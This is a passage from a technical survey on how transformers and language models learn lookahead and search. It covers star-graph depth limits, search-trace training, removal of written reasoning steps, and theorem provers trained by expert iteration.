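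The result is hard to predict. Search targets might speed up planning by giving the network a good answer for every position. But walking in circles doesn't help a strong search, so a network that copied the search closely would not learn to gain time that way. It would have to plan faster or rely more on heuristics.

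## Path-finding on graphs: how many steps fit in one forward pass

In Sokoban and chess, researchers rarely know how many steps ahead a network must look to find the right move, because a heuristic may produce the same move. Path-finding on a graph removes much of that uncertainty. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and the network must name the first node on the route from a start to a target. An exact search program can compute the right answer for as many graphs as an experiment needs. Researchers choose how many edges separate the start from the target and can build the graph so that nothing near the start reveals the answer.

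### A star graph

Suppose node 7 is the centre of a star with three branches. From the centre outwards, one branch runs through nodes 2, 9 and 4, another through 5, 1 and 8, and the last through 3, 6 and 0. The network receives the nine edges in random order (6–0, 7–5, 2–9, 1–8 and so on), followed by the start, 7, and the target, 8. The correct answer is 5.

The edges at the centre do not distinguish 5 from 2 or 3, because each of these nodes has one edge to the centre and one leading away from it, the branches are equally long, and the numbers are arbitrary labels. A network that has only learned to name a neighbour of the centre is right a third of the time. To do better, it has to connect the edges along a branch. It could follow the branches outwards until one reaches 8, or work backwards from 8 to 1 and then to 5, which is next to the centre.

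Working backwards from the target takes less computation because only one route leads back, so there are no alternatives to compare. A network that reliably solves star graphs must therefore use information from further along a branch, which is a form of lookahead, but it does not need to compare branches, which internal search would require.

### The depth ceiling

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star graphs to measure how many steps a network can learn to take before it writes anything. They count each edge between the centre and the target as a step, so the example above is a three-step problem, although working backwards takes only two lookups. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth, so it never saw an easier version of its problem, and gave it only the correct first node as the answer, without the rest of the route.

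At each depth, they tried graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model passed if, for at least one of these, it beat guessing by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tests. The deepest graphs that each model passed were:

| Model | Preparation | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
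| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer has 1.6 million parameters, and the others are large language models already trained on huge amounts of text. GPT-5.4's ceiling might be higher than seven with fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task), but OpenAI does not offer that for this model. Xu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning so that it had to answer at once.

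The small transformer solved three-step graphs perfectly with up to five branches, but at four steps it did no better than guessing. Versions with 16 and 32 layers also failed at four steps. Graph size does not explain the failures, since GPT-4o solved three-step graphs with ten branches (31 nodes) but failed on six-step graphs with two branches (13 nodes).

The exact ceilings for the language models are less certain. The larger models received fewer training examples, and 100 graphs is very few for learning a new procedure. Qwen 3-32B solved five-step graphs with four or five branches but not with two or three, which should be no harder. Success near the limit may therefore depend partly on chance differences between training runs. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data alone would remove the ceiling, because performance drops from near-perfect to random guessing when the depth increases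 by one step.

A model could also carry out more steps than it was directly trained on. Models fine-tuned only on five-step graphs performed above chance on graphs of up to eight steps, although models fine-tuned on six-step graphs never did better than chance. When models failed beyond their training depth, they often named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first one. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. A model that works backwards from the target and runs out of steps before it reaches the centre would be expected to make this kind of error.

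The language models no longer had difficulty once they were trained to write out the route back from the target. They learned to solve 20-step graphs in only about 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues then taught the small transformer to write the route and gradually removed the written steps from its training answers. It then solved six-step graphs with two branches in a single forward pass, twice the depth it had reached when trained only on final answers. With three, four or five branches, it still solved graphs of at most three steps, and with ten it failed even at three.

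The small transformer's attention also suggests that it works backwards from the target. On the graphs it could solve that had at least three branches, attention concentrated on the correct branch, near the target in the early layers and closer to the centre in later ones. Xu and colleagues did not test this interpretation by altering the attention weights.

### Why final answers teach so little

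Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the star-graph task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They trained transformers and a recurrent network called Mamba to write the whole path from the centre to the target. The models fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly but chose the first node no better than chance.

The usual way of training language models allows a shortcut here, because the model sees the correct earlier nodes while it learns to predict each one. In the example, once the model has received 5, it can find 1 by looking up the next edge, and then 8 in the same way. Only the first node requires lookahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. When they gave trained models a random neighbour of the centre as the first node, the models almost always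 followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

The first node is hard to learn by itself because partial progress does not lower the training loss. Suppose the network has to apply five operations in a row and has ten candidates for each, which makes 100,000 combinations. A network that gets four operations right and one wrong still ends at an arbitrary node, so its answers are no better than guesses. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn such a task grows exponentially with the number of operations. This argument also applies to the experiments of Xu and colleagues, where the shortcut was impossible because the answer was a single node.

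The two sets of results disagree less than they seem to. Frydenlund (2024) points out in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* that the earlier failure occurred even with two branches and paths of five nodes, counting the centre. Such a path takes four steps, and the small transformer of Xu and colleagues also failed at four steps. But the shortcut may also hurt performance somewhat on shallower graphs. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained models on whole paths and found poor results even at a path length of three.

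Training on reversed paths shows that the failure does not come from a lack of network capacity. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that even small models could learn to write the path from the target to the centre, because each node then follows from a single lookup. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the original failure to how models train under next-token prediction.

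Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that small changes to the training data made the original task learnable, such as picking the target from anywhere on the branch instead of always using its end, or mixing branches of different lengths. Both changes leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut cannot be the only cause of the failure. Frydenlund's explanation is that the changes add shorter versions of the same problem, and a network can build up from these to the longer ones. However, none of the methods tried kept working as the graphs grew.

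In another star-graph experiment, Frydenlund asked models to list the first node of every branch together with its last node before answering. The models did not have to choose between branches, since they had to trace them all, yet only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. He concludes that the difficulty lies in connecting the edges, not in planning. If so, the depth ceiling measures how long a chain of lookups a network can learn, and gives little evidence of how many alternatives it could weigh.

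### Training on mixed depths

With a full range of difficulties in the training data, a small network can learn to look much further ahead. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained six-layer transformers on graphs with up to 41 nodes and one-way edges. Their generator spread the problems evenly over the number of steps required, from 1 to 20, and removed features that would let a heuristic find the answer. After 883 million examples, the network was nearly perfect on new graphs across that range. (Xu and colleagues summarise the result more cautiously, as at least 15 steps.)

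The same kind of network had low accuracy on five-step problems when it was trained on ordinary random graphs. Problems on these graphs usually require only one or two steps, and the chance of a longer problem falls exponentially with its length. A network trained evenly on problems of up to 12 steps could also solve problems of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

The difference between 3 steps and 20 can't be attributed to mixed depths alone, because Saparov and colleagues also used almost 9,000 times as many examples as Xu and colleagues used for their small transformer, and their network could pass information between any two positions in the input, while Xu and colleagues' could only pass it forwards. Frydenlund's experiments isolate the effect of mixed depths better. With the same architecture and 100 million examples, training on a single graph size failed and training on mixed lengths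 succeeded, though only on small graphs.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect easy examples to help. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a chain of k table lookups. A broad class of learning methods that use the data only through averages needs exponentially many examples in k if it sees only final answers and has limited computing time. A transformer trained on one lookup, then two, four, eight and so on can learn the chain from only polynomially many.

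Mixed depths did not solve the problem of scale. When Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on larger graphs, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero. On graphs of 31 nodes, networks with more parameters did not reliably learn the task from fewer examples. Networks allowed to write out their search also had more difficulty as the graphs grew.

### How trained networks trace a path

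Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) give the clearest account of a learned method in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They trained a six-layer transformer to write the path from the root of a randomly shaped 16-node tree to a chosen leaf. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

The network works backwards from the goal, a method Brinkmann and colleagues call backward chaining. Its first layer stores both ends of each edge at one position and copies the goal to the position where the network will give its answer. Each later layer finds the edge leading to the current node and moves up to that node's parent. Five such layers can therefore climb five edges.

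To test this account, they replaced one layer's attention output with the output from a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. If the layer passes on only that node's identity, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

For longer paths, the network also used positions that held no needed information, such as the separators between edges, to trace other parts of the tree at the same time. It then joined these pieces to the path from the goal. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these positions, predictions changed substantially only for paths longer than five edges. In hard cases, a heuristic also raised the probability of children of the current node that were not dead ends.

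The trees probably made this method easier to learn than star graphs would have. In a star graph, the rest of the path is forced after the first choice, but in a tree, the path may reach another fork, where choosing the next node is a shorter version of the original problem. A single training path can therefore contain both hard and easy examples.

Saparov and colleagues found a method that could cover more than one edge per layer. For each node, their network stores a set of other nodes that can be reached from it. If the set for node 1 includes 3 and the set for node 3 includes 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for node 1. Merging two sets of equal size can double the distance covered, so the reach can grow from 1 edge to 2, 4, 8 and so on with each layer.

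The researchers changed individual attention weights and parts of the input on 2,000 graphs and recorded which changes affected later steps. The merging method accounted for almost all of the trained networks' answers, but not for an untrained network's. The trained networks did not always merge the largest sets available, which may be why the one trained on up to 12 steps could not go beyond 14.

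This method is closer to internal search than backward chaining, because the network could store what lies beyond each possible first step and choose the step that leads to the goal. But the test only required an unbroken series of merges along the correct path, so it did not show that the network also traces the wrong branches and rejects them by comparison.

### The horizon theorem

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that repeated doubling can give a transformer a long horizon. For every k of at least 3, they constructed a k-layer transformer that performs a depth-first search with a lookahead horizon of

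L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

Depth-first search follows one branch until it finds the target or reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another. The transformer writes down each move. Before each move, it checks whether any unvisited neighbour would lead to the target within L steps in total. If one would, it moves there. Otherwise it continues the depth-first search.

The layers divide the work as follows:

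1. The first layer brings the two ends of each edge together.
2. The second records which nodes lie one step away from each end.
3. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that distance. If a node's record covers everything within four steps, and the nodes in it have records of the same size, combining them covers everything within eight.
4. The last layer checks which neighbours have the target in their records and chooses the move.

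In an eight-layer network, five layers double the distance, taking it from 1 to 32. The step to the neighbour brings the total to 33. Backward chaining would cover only seven edges, one per layer after a first layer that prepares the edges.

Ma and Sojoudi chose the weights of their lookahead network by hand, gave it vectors that grow with the number of nodes in the graph, and let information flow both ways between positions. The eight-layer transformer in Xu and colleagues' experiment had a fixed vector size of 128 and passed information only forwards. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that this transformer used 3 of its 33 possible steps.

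The two models also have different tasks. The theorem's model writes its moves, so it can back out of a wrong branch and still find a target more than 33 steps away. A model that must answer with a single node can't correct a wrong choice. Within the horizon, though, the theorem concerns a single forward pass, because the network checks for the target before it writes its next move.

The theorem guarantees that some transformer can search the number of steps the formula gives, but other designs may do better. For six layers the formula gives nine steps, whereas the six-layer network that Saparov and colleagues trained handled 20 on graphs of limited size.

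Ma and Sojoudi proved that training can find a graph search, but only for a two-layer network without the doubling layers. They fixed the first layer and trained the second on part of a depth-first search through one small graph, repeated with the nodes relabelled. Their proof does not cover training the lookahead layers or learning from final answers alone.

### Three separate limits

The number of steps a network can take in one forward pass depends separately on what it can represent, what method training finds and how far the network can execute that method. The small transformer could represent six steps on two-branch graphs but learned only three when trained on final answers. Qwen 3-32B could execute eight steps with a method it had learned on five-step problems. Extra layers increase the number of steps a network can represent, but they don't help if training fails to find a method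 that uses them, as happened with the 32-layer transformer.

The range of difficulty in the training data may therefore matter as much as the quality of the answers when a network learns to imitate search. If the data contain only hard problems, the network can be left with no way to learn the intermediate steps, even if a perfect search has labeled every problem correctly. Games usually supply easier problems without being designed to, since a position six moves from checkmate leads to positions five, four and three moves away. This may have helped Leela's network develop its lookahead, which extends weakly to seven plies. Researchers could test the idea by training two chess networks on the same number of searched positions, one with short forced wins in its data and one without, and comparing how far ahead each looks.

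## Language models trained on search results and search traces

Star graphs stopped being difficult for language models once the models could write out the route. The text stores intermediate results, and the model runs another forward pass for each new word. A language model can therefore search in its text, inside the network, or partly in each. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that learn from reasoning found by tree search, and describes such training as "internalizing deliberative behavior into model parameters". Better answers after training don't show that the network searches internally, because the model may only have learned to write a search, or to write text that looks like one.

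### One problem in three formats

In the number game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 4, 6 and 9, and the target is 30. A search program tries 6 + 9, finds that 15 and 4 cannot make 30, goes back and tries 9 − 4. Developers can train a model on the answer alone, on a written trace of the search, or on a trace that they gradually remove:

| Training format | Text the model learns to write |
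|---|---|
| Answer alone | (9 − 4) × 6 |
| Written trace | 6 + 9 = 15. 15 + 4 = 19, no. 15 − 4 = 11, no. 15 × 4 = 60, no. Go back. 9 − 4 = 5. 5 × 6 = 30, yes. Answer: (9 − 4) × 6 |
| Gradual removal, halfway | 9 − 4 = 5. 5 × 6 = 30, yes. Answer: (9 − 4) × 6 |
| Gradual removal, at the end | (9 − 4) × 6 |

Gradual removal deletes the trace starting with its first steps. Halfway through, the failed attempt is gone, so the model has to choose 9 − 4 without first writing down why 6 + 9 fails. By the end, the training examples are identical to those used to train a model on answers alone. If this model still does better than one that never saw a trace, training on the written steps has changed what the network computes internally.

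In many experiments the "answer" is a full solution, such as a list of moves, without the attempts that failed.

### Learning to write a search

*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) trained agents on the intermediate computations of the program that chose the expert's actions. At run time, the agents generated these computations step by step before acting. In navigation, robot manipulation and games, they handled new layouts much better than agents that had learned from actions alone, but each decision took more computation.

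*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea to train transformers on mazes and Sokoban. A\* always expands the position with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. The researchers logged every position that A\* added to its list of candidates or finished with, along with both numbers. One group of models learned to write this log and then the plan, and the other learned to write only the plan.

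In mazes, the logs helped most when training data were scarce. With 100,000 examples or fewer, even the smallest model trained on logs did much better than a far larger plan-only model. On more than 90% of new mazes, the models wrote logs thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) without a single error. The advantage was smaller on 200 new Sokoban puzzles:

| Parameters | Training text | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves |
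|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Plans only | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| 45 million | Logs and plans | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 45 million | Logs and plans, then shortened logs | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 175 million | Plans only | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| 175 million | Logs and plans | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| 757 million | Plans only | 96.5% | 92.2% |

The largest plan-only model solved the most puzzles, so strong play did not require writing out a search. It may have planned internally, as the DRC network does, or relied on heuristics.

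Lehnert and colleagues call the model trained on shortened logs Searchformer. To make it, they had the 45-million-parameter model write 32 logs for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that led to an optimal plan, and trained the model on it if it was shorter than the original. After three rounds, the logs were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. Searchformer had therefore learned to skip positions that A* would have examined, which requires evaluating positions better than A*'s distance estimate does. The network has to do this in its forward passes, so some of the evaluation has moved out of the text, though it might rely on a heuristic rather than lookahead.

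In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models on searches that often failed. They ran 12 simple search strategies on 500,000 Countdown problems with four numbers each, and only 57% of the searches reached the target. A model trained on these traces solved 51.27% of problems with new numbers. The same model trained instead on 500,000 correct solutions, without any failed attempts, solved 25.73%.

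Part of this advantage may come from extra attempts. Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the model's output, and a model that writes out a search can try many paths, while one that writes only a solution gets one attempt. The search model was also slightly less accurate than the average of the programs it learned from, although it had to do its own arithmetic and made about two errors per trace.

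The traces list the options a program explored but leave out its estimates of how promising each one was, so the model has to work out internally what to try next. It did not settle on any single strategy from its training data. The overlap between the positions it visited and those each strategy visited ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 would be a complete match.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own successful searches, and separately with a reward for short, correct searches. The first method raised accuracy by about five percentage points and the second by about six, and the models found solutions after visiting fewer positions. They also solved about 36% of 10,000 problems on which the original searches had failed, and about 4% of another 10,000 that none of the 12 strategies could solve. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced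 Self-Training* (2024) continued this work by inserting the steps of a correct solution into the model's own failed searches, so that each step follows an attempt the model might plausibly have made.

### Traces from the wrong maze

A model might write a valid search and then ignore it when giving its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested how much the content of a trace matters. They trained models with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. Some models learned from plans alone and others from plans with A* logs. A third group learned from swapped logs, each taken from a different maze with a different start and goal.

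On mazes with no loops, the plan-only model found a valid path in 10.0% of cases, and the model with correct logs in 79.9%. The model with swapped logs reached 83.3%, although none of its logs described a valid search of the maze it was given. On mazes with loops, generated the same way as Searchformer's, the model with swapped logs reached 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model with correct logs.

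A log from another maze contains no information about the right path through the maze being solved, so the models with swapped logs must have found the path another way. The thousands of irrelevant tokens may have given the network extra forward passes to work on the maze, or the long logs may have improved training in a way that has little to do with search. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped logs, accuracy first fell and then rose as the share of swapped logs grew. They concluded that a consistent format matters more than correct content. *Position* (2025), from the same group, also defends this view.

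The result shows that a correct trace isn't needed for good answers, but a model that has learned from correct traces may still use them. For one such model, 97.7% of correct plans on mazes without loops came after a fully valid trace. In a separate experiment with less training data, the share fell from 87.9% on mazes of the usual difficulty to 51.8% on those that needed the longest searches.

Rewarding correct answers can further weaken the link between valid logs and correct plans. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the model for mazes with loops further, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans whether or not the logs were valid. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct plans with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. They also found that the original Searchformer produced correct plans after invalid logs. The original evaluation of Searchformer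 did not include this check.

The length of a log also does not reliably indicate how much searching a problem needs. For the model without loops in its training data, the rank correlation between log length and the length of A*'s search was 0.98 on mazes like those in training, but 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes.

A more direct test would be to edit a valid log so that it favours another route, then check whether the plan changes. Researchers did something similar when they altered the planned routes inside Sokoban networks.

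*Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) describes a model that sees only one block of its written record at a time. That block has to contain everything the model needs for the next step, so the text drives the answer by design. The model solved more than 99% of problems in two stacking and sorting puzzles. A version that stored its record as a stack ran depth-first search in mazes and solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. However, the model has learned the individual steps of a known procedure and depends on an outer program to repeat them.

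### A* traces for proofs

In a proof, the written steps are part of the answer, so a trace from another problem would be wrong. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with one and three billion parameters to prove statements from facts and rules written in English. For example, if Abraham is a parent of Isaac and Isaac is an ancestor of Jacob, a rule allows the conclusion that Abraham is an ancestor of Jacob. A correct conclusion may not help prove the goal, so the model has to choose which conclusions to draw.

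The training traces came from three versions of the search. One used no estimate of the distance to the goal, which makes it Dijkstra's algorithm. Another used a rough estimate based on which rules depend on which, and the third used the exact distance. Some models also received reinforcement learning after learning to imitate the traces.

Before training, the models proved almost nothing. On the ProofWriter collection, the larger one eventually reached 93.5%, compared with 79.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model that saw only worked examples in its prompt. After imitation alone, the models' main weakness was accuracy. They copied the order of the search closely, and their correct proofs contained about as few unnecessary steps as the original algorithm's. This comparison may overstate their efficiency somewhat, because Opedal and colleagues could measure it only on the problems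 that a model solved.

The exact distance was the best guide on ProofWriter, where there are few possible steps. On a second collection with longer proofs and more branches, models trained with the exact distance proved far fewer statements, although their successful searches were short. Traces from the search with no estimate gave the highest accuracy but led to many unnecessary steps.

A likely reason is that the two kinds of trace require different amounts of foresight from the network. With an exact estimate of the distance to the goal, the trace goes almost straight there, so a model can copy it only by identifying which conclusion will be useful several steps later, which requires lookahead or a very good heuristic within a forward pass. The trace of a search with no estimate also includes the alternatives, so predicting the next step requires less foresight. Opedal and colleagues also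 suggest that the true distance is hard to learn in a large search space, but they expect more data to help.

Reinforcement learning involved a similar trade-off. On ProofWriter, rewarding only correct proofs gave the highest accuracy. Rewards based on A*'s priorities gave more efficient searches, with somewhat lower accuracy.

### External and "internal" planning in board games

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compares two ways of adding search to a language model. The model has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on game data written as text. Given a chess position, it can list every legal move with an estimated chance of winning, then name the best move. It can also work out the position that follows a move.

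In external planning, an ordinary program runs MCTS and calls the model to generate and evaluate positions. The model was rated 2923 without this search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move, and 3209 with 2,000. These ratings are on a different scale from those in the ChessBench tournament, and the ChessBench transformer scored 2926 on the scale used here.

Schultz and colleagues use "internal search" to mean search that the model writes out as text. In a single call, the model writes a minimax tree with the moves, the resulting positions and their values, and then gives its choice. To teach this format, the researchers built trees up to three levels deep, labelled the chess positions with Stockfish's evaluations, and trained the model on a mixture of trees and its original data. The written trees do not show whether the network also searches in its activations.

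The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when it could write larger trees. In one position, its initial choice was a move to d6. After it wrote out its three most promising moves one step further, its choice changed to a capture on g6, the only winning move. This fits the idea that the choice depends on the tree, since the new information appears in the text before the choice changes. But writing a larger tree also takes more forward passes, and the maze results show that extra text can help even when its content is irrelevant. Replacing the written values with false ones would better test whether the choice depends on the tree's content.

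The same question applies to reasoning that models develop without learning from a search program. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) used GPT-5 to convert models' written reasoning in a board game into trees, with a node for every move they considered. It found that the models' planning was short-sighted. These trees record what the models wrote, which may differ from what determined their moves.

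### From board games to mathematics

Language models trained on search records might also learn reasoning that is useful outside the original task. Molfetta and colleagues trained MuZero-style programs on four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game and uses it in MCTS. After 50 simulations, the researchers converted the program's search record into a short text giving the chosen move, at most one alternative and, where available, an opponent's reply. They replayed every line to check that it was legal.

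In the main training method, on-policy self-distillation, the language model (the student) wrote its own response to a position instead of learning to copy these texts. A frozen teacher model with access to the search record gave probabilities for each next word, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. At test time, the student received no search information.

Training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% to 36.6%, and its win rate in 15 games not used in training from 15% to 45%. To test whether the search content mattered, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the training with moves and short explanations from a simple rule-based player that did not search. That version reached 33.9% in mathematics and won 35% of its games. Training without search content therefore produced almost four fifths of the gain in mathematics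 and two thirds of the gain in games.

The remaining difference may not be due to search either, because the two teachers chose different moves and explained them differently. The results for other models were also mixed:

| Model | Mathematics: before, rule-based control, search records | New games won: before, rule-based control, search records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1%, 33.9%, 36.6% | 15%, 35%, 45% |
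| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 48.3%, 51.0%, 51.4% | 45%, 45%, 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 74.9%, 74.9%, 75.0% | 53.7%, 55.8%, 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5%, 19.3%, 19.2% | 45%, 50%, 50% |

The search records have a clearer advantage in games than in mathematics. Molfetta and colleagues also found that the trained model won more often when its moves matched those of a fresh search, but any method of choosing good moves would produce that pattern.

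Directly copying the search texts worked less well. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average to 30.3% but lowered the share of positions in which the model gave a legal move from 65.0% to 34.9%. Text from an expert's search can thus be a poor example for a student model that makes different mistakes.

Other developers use search in training without teaching the model to write out a search. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) ran Monte Carlo tree search over partial solutions while training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model learned from correct solutions that the search found and from the wrong ones in which the model had been most confident. The search also scored individual steps, but the model did not learn to reproduce the tree. The model reached 62.95% average accuracy with 5.7 times less computing time than a longer training run without tree search.

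### Removing the written steps

Training a model with written reasoning steps and then removing them is the closest test of whether it can learn to do that reasoning internally. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) did this indirectly, by training a second network to predict the hidden states of a teacher that wrote out its steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. They started with a model that could write the steps and continued training it, deleting a few more tokens from the beginning of the steps in each round.

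For 12 × 34, the full text includes the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. The model first learns to write all of it. Later examples leave out the 48, then the plus sign, then the 360, until only 408 remains. The researchers also removed a few extra tokens at random, so that the model practiced some of the next stage before reaching it. The method worked less well when they deleted tokens from the end or removed them too quickly.

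With this training, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time without writing any steps. The same model trained only on answers solved none of the nine-digit problems and 29% of the four-digit ones. Since both models wrote only the answer by the end of training, the difference in accuracy must come from what they had learned to compute internally.

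The model writes the answer one digit at a time, starting with the last digit, so it can spread the calculation over about 19 tokens rather than doing it all in one forward pass. With written steps it would need about 265 tokens.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) analyzed a model trained by gradual removal and found that it computed the long-range dependencies between digits that multiplication requires. Models trained in the ordinary way did not learn these dependencies. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the dependencies arise only because the digits are written in a single line. On a two-dimensional grid, multiplication needs only local steps, and a model with 321 parameters can do it. The difficulty that gradual removal overcame may therefore have come from how the problem was written.

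The method recovered much less on school word problems, where the steps vary from one problem to the next:

| Model | Answers only | Steps removed | Steps written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Mistral kept a little under half of the benefit of written steps, and Phi-3 kept almost none. Even in multiplication, GPT-2 Small still needed some of the steps for 11-digit numbers. With the others removed, it was more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as with the full text.

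Long multiplication follows a fixed sequence of steps, and the worked solutions to the word problems do not explore alternatives and reject them, so neither task is a search. The closest case is the star graph with two branches, where removing the written route doubled the depth that a small transformer could solve. But that route ran straight back from the target and included no failed attempts. Real search traces are also much longer: a Countdown search with five numbers can take 60,000 tokens, while the steps for nine-digit multiplication take 246. A few forward passes could not carry out all the steps of such a search, so if the trace were removed, the network would have to learn a shorter method or lose accuracy.

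Newer methods replace the written steps with hidden vectors that the network passes to itself, which preserves some of the extra computation. *SIM-CoT* (2025) distinguishes these methods by what they supervise during training. Coconut supervises only the final answer, CODI matches the model's reasoning to that of a teacher that writes out its steps, and SIM-CoT supervises each hidden step separately, which makes training more stable. If such a model learned to search, researchers could not read the alternatives it considered as text and would have to look for them with probes and interventions, as they did in Leela and the Sokoban networks.

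## Theorem provers trained by expert iteration

In formal mathematics, a program checks every step of a proof, so a search for proofs leaves an exact record of which steps worked. Developers use these records to train networks that propose proof steps, much as AlphaZero's developers trained a policy network on visit counts. But most train the policy only on steps from finished proofs, which limits what it can learn about the rest of the search.

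### Goals, tactics and a checker

Mathematicians write formal proofs in systems such as Lean and Metamath. The goal is the statement to prove. A tactic is a command that replaces a goal with zero or more subgoals, such that proving all of them proves the goal. The system rejects any tactic that does not apply, and the proof is complete when no subgoals remain.

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) gives the example of proving 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath, whose library defines 5 as 4 + 1. One available rule is that A = C follows from A = B and B = C. The rule works for any B, so the prover has to come up with a useful one. Choosing B = 4 + 1 leaves two subgoals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The definition of 5 proves 4 + 1 = 5 at once, and proving 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 takes a few more steps.

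Suppose the network also proposes B = 6. The checker accepts this tactic because the rule holds for any B, but the new subgoals, 3 + 2 = 6 and 6 = 5, are false. The search might never exhaust this branch, because it could apply the same rule to 6 = 5 to get 6 = 7 and 7 = 5, and so on. Unlike a chess program, which refutes a bad move by finding the opponent's best reply, a proof search often abandons a bad tactic when another one works, without determining why it was bad.

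### From GPT-f to AlphaProof

Polu and Sutskever's prover, GPT-f, was a 774-million-parameter language model first trained on about three million steps from human proofs. Its search kept a list of unproved goals. At each turn, the program took the goal reached through the series of tactics that the model rated most probable, sampled 32 tactics for it and added the resulting subgoals to the list. If the model assigned B = 4 + 1 a probability of 0.3 and B = 6 a probability of 0.1, the search would work on the subgoals of B = 4 + 1 first. Polu and Sutskever added the proofs that the search found to the training data, retrained the model and searched again. In the final tests, one attempt at a theorem could expand 256 goals and try up to 8,192 tactics.

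In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) moved the method to Lean, where proofs are typically a tenth as long, and ran more rounds of the loop. They also gave the prover thousands of extra statements without proofs, ranging from easy to hard. Each proof attempt could expand up to 512 goals, trying eight tactics on each.

In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) replaced the list with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. A chess search follows one reply at a time, but in a proof every subgoal must be proved, so their search follows all the subgoals of a chosen tactic together. A value network called the critic estimates the chance of proving each subgoal, and the search multiplies these estimates. If the critic gave the two subgoals of B = 4 + 1 chances of 0.6 and 0.9, the tactic would score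 0.54. The searches also received an updated network every five minutes rather than at the end of each round.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which ran the loop on a much larger scale. A language model translated about one million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. The search budget for a statement started at 250 simulations and grew by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000.

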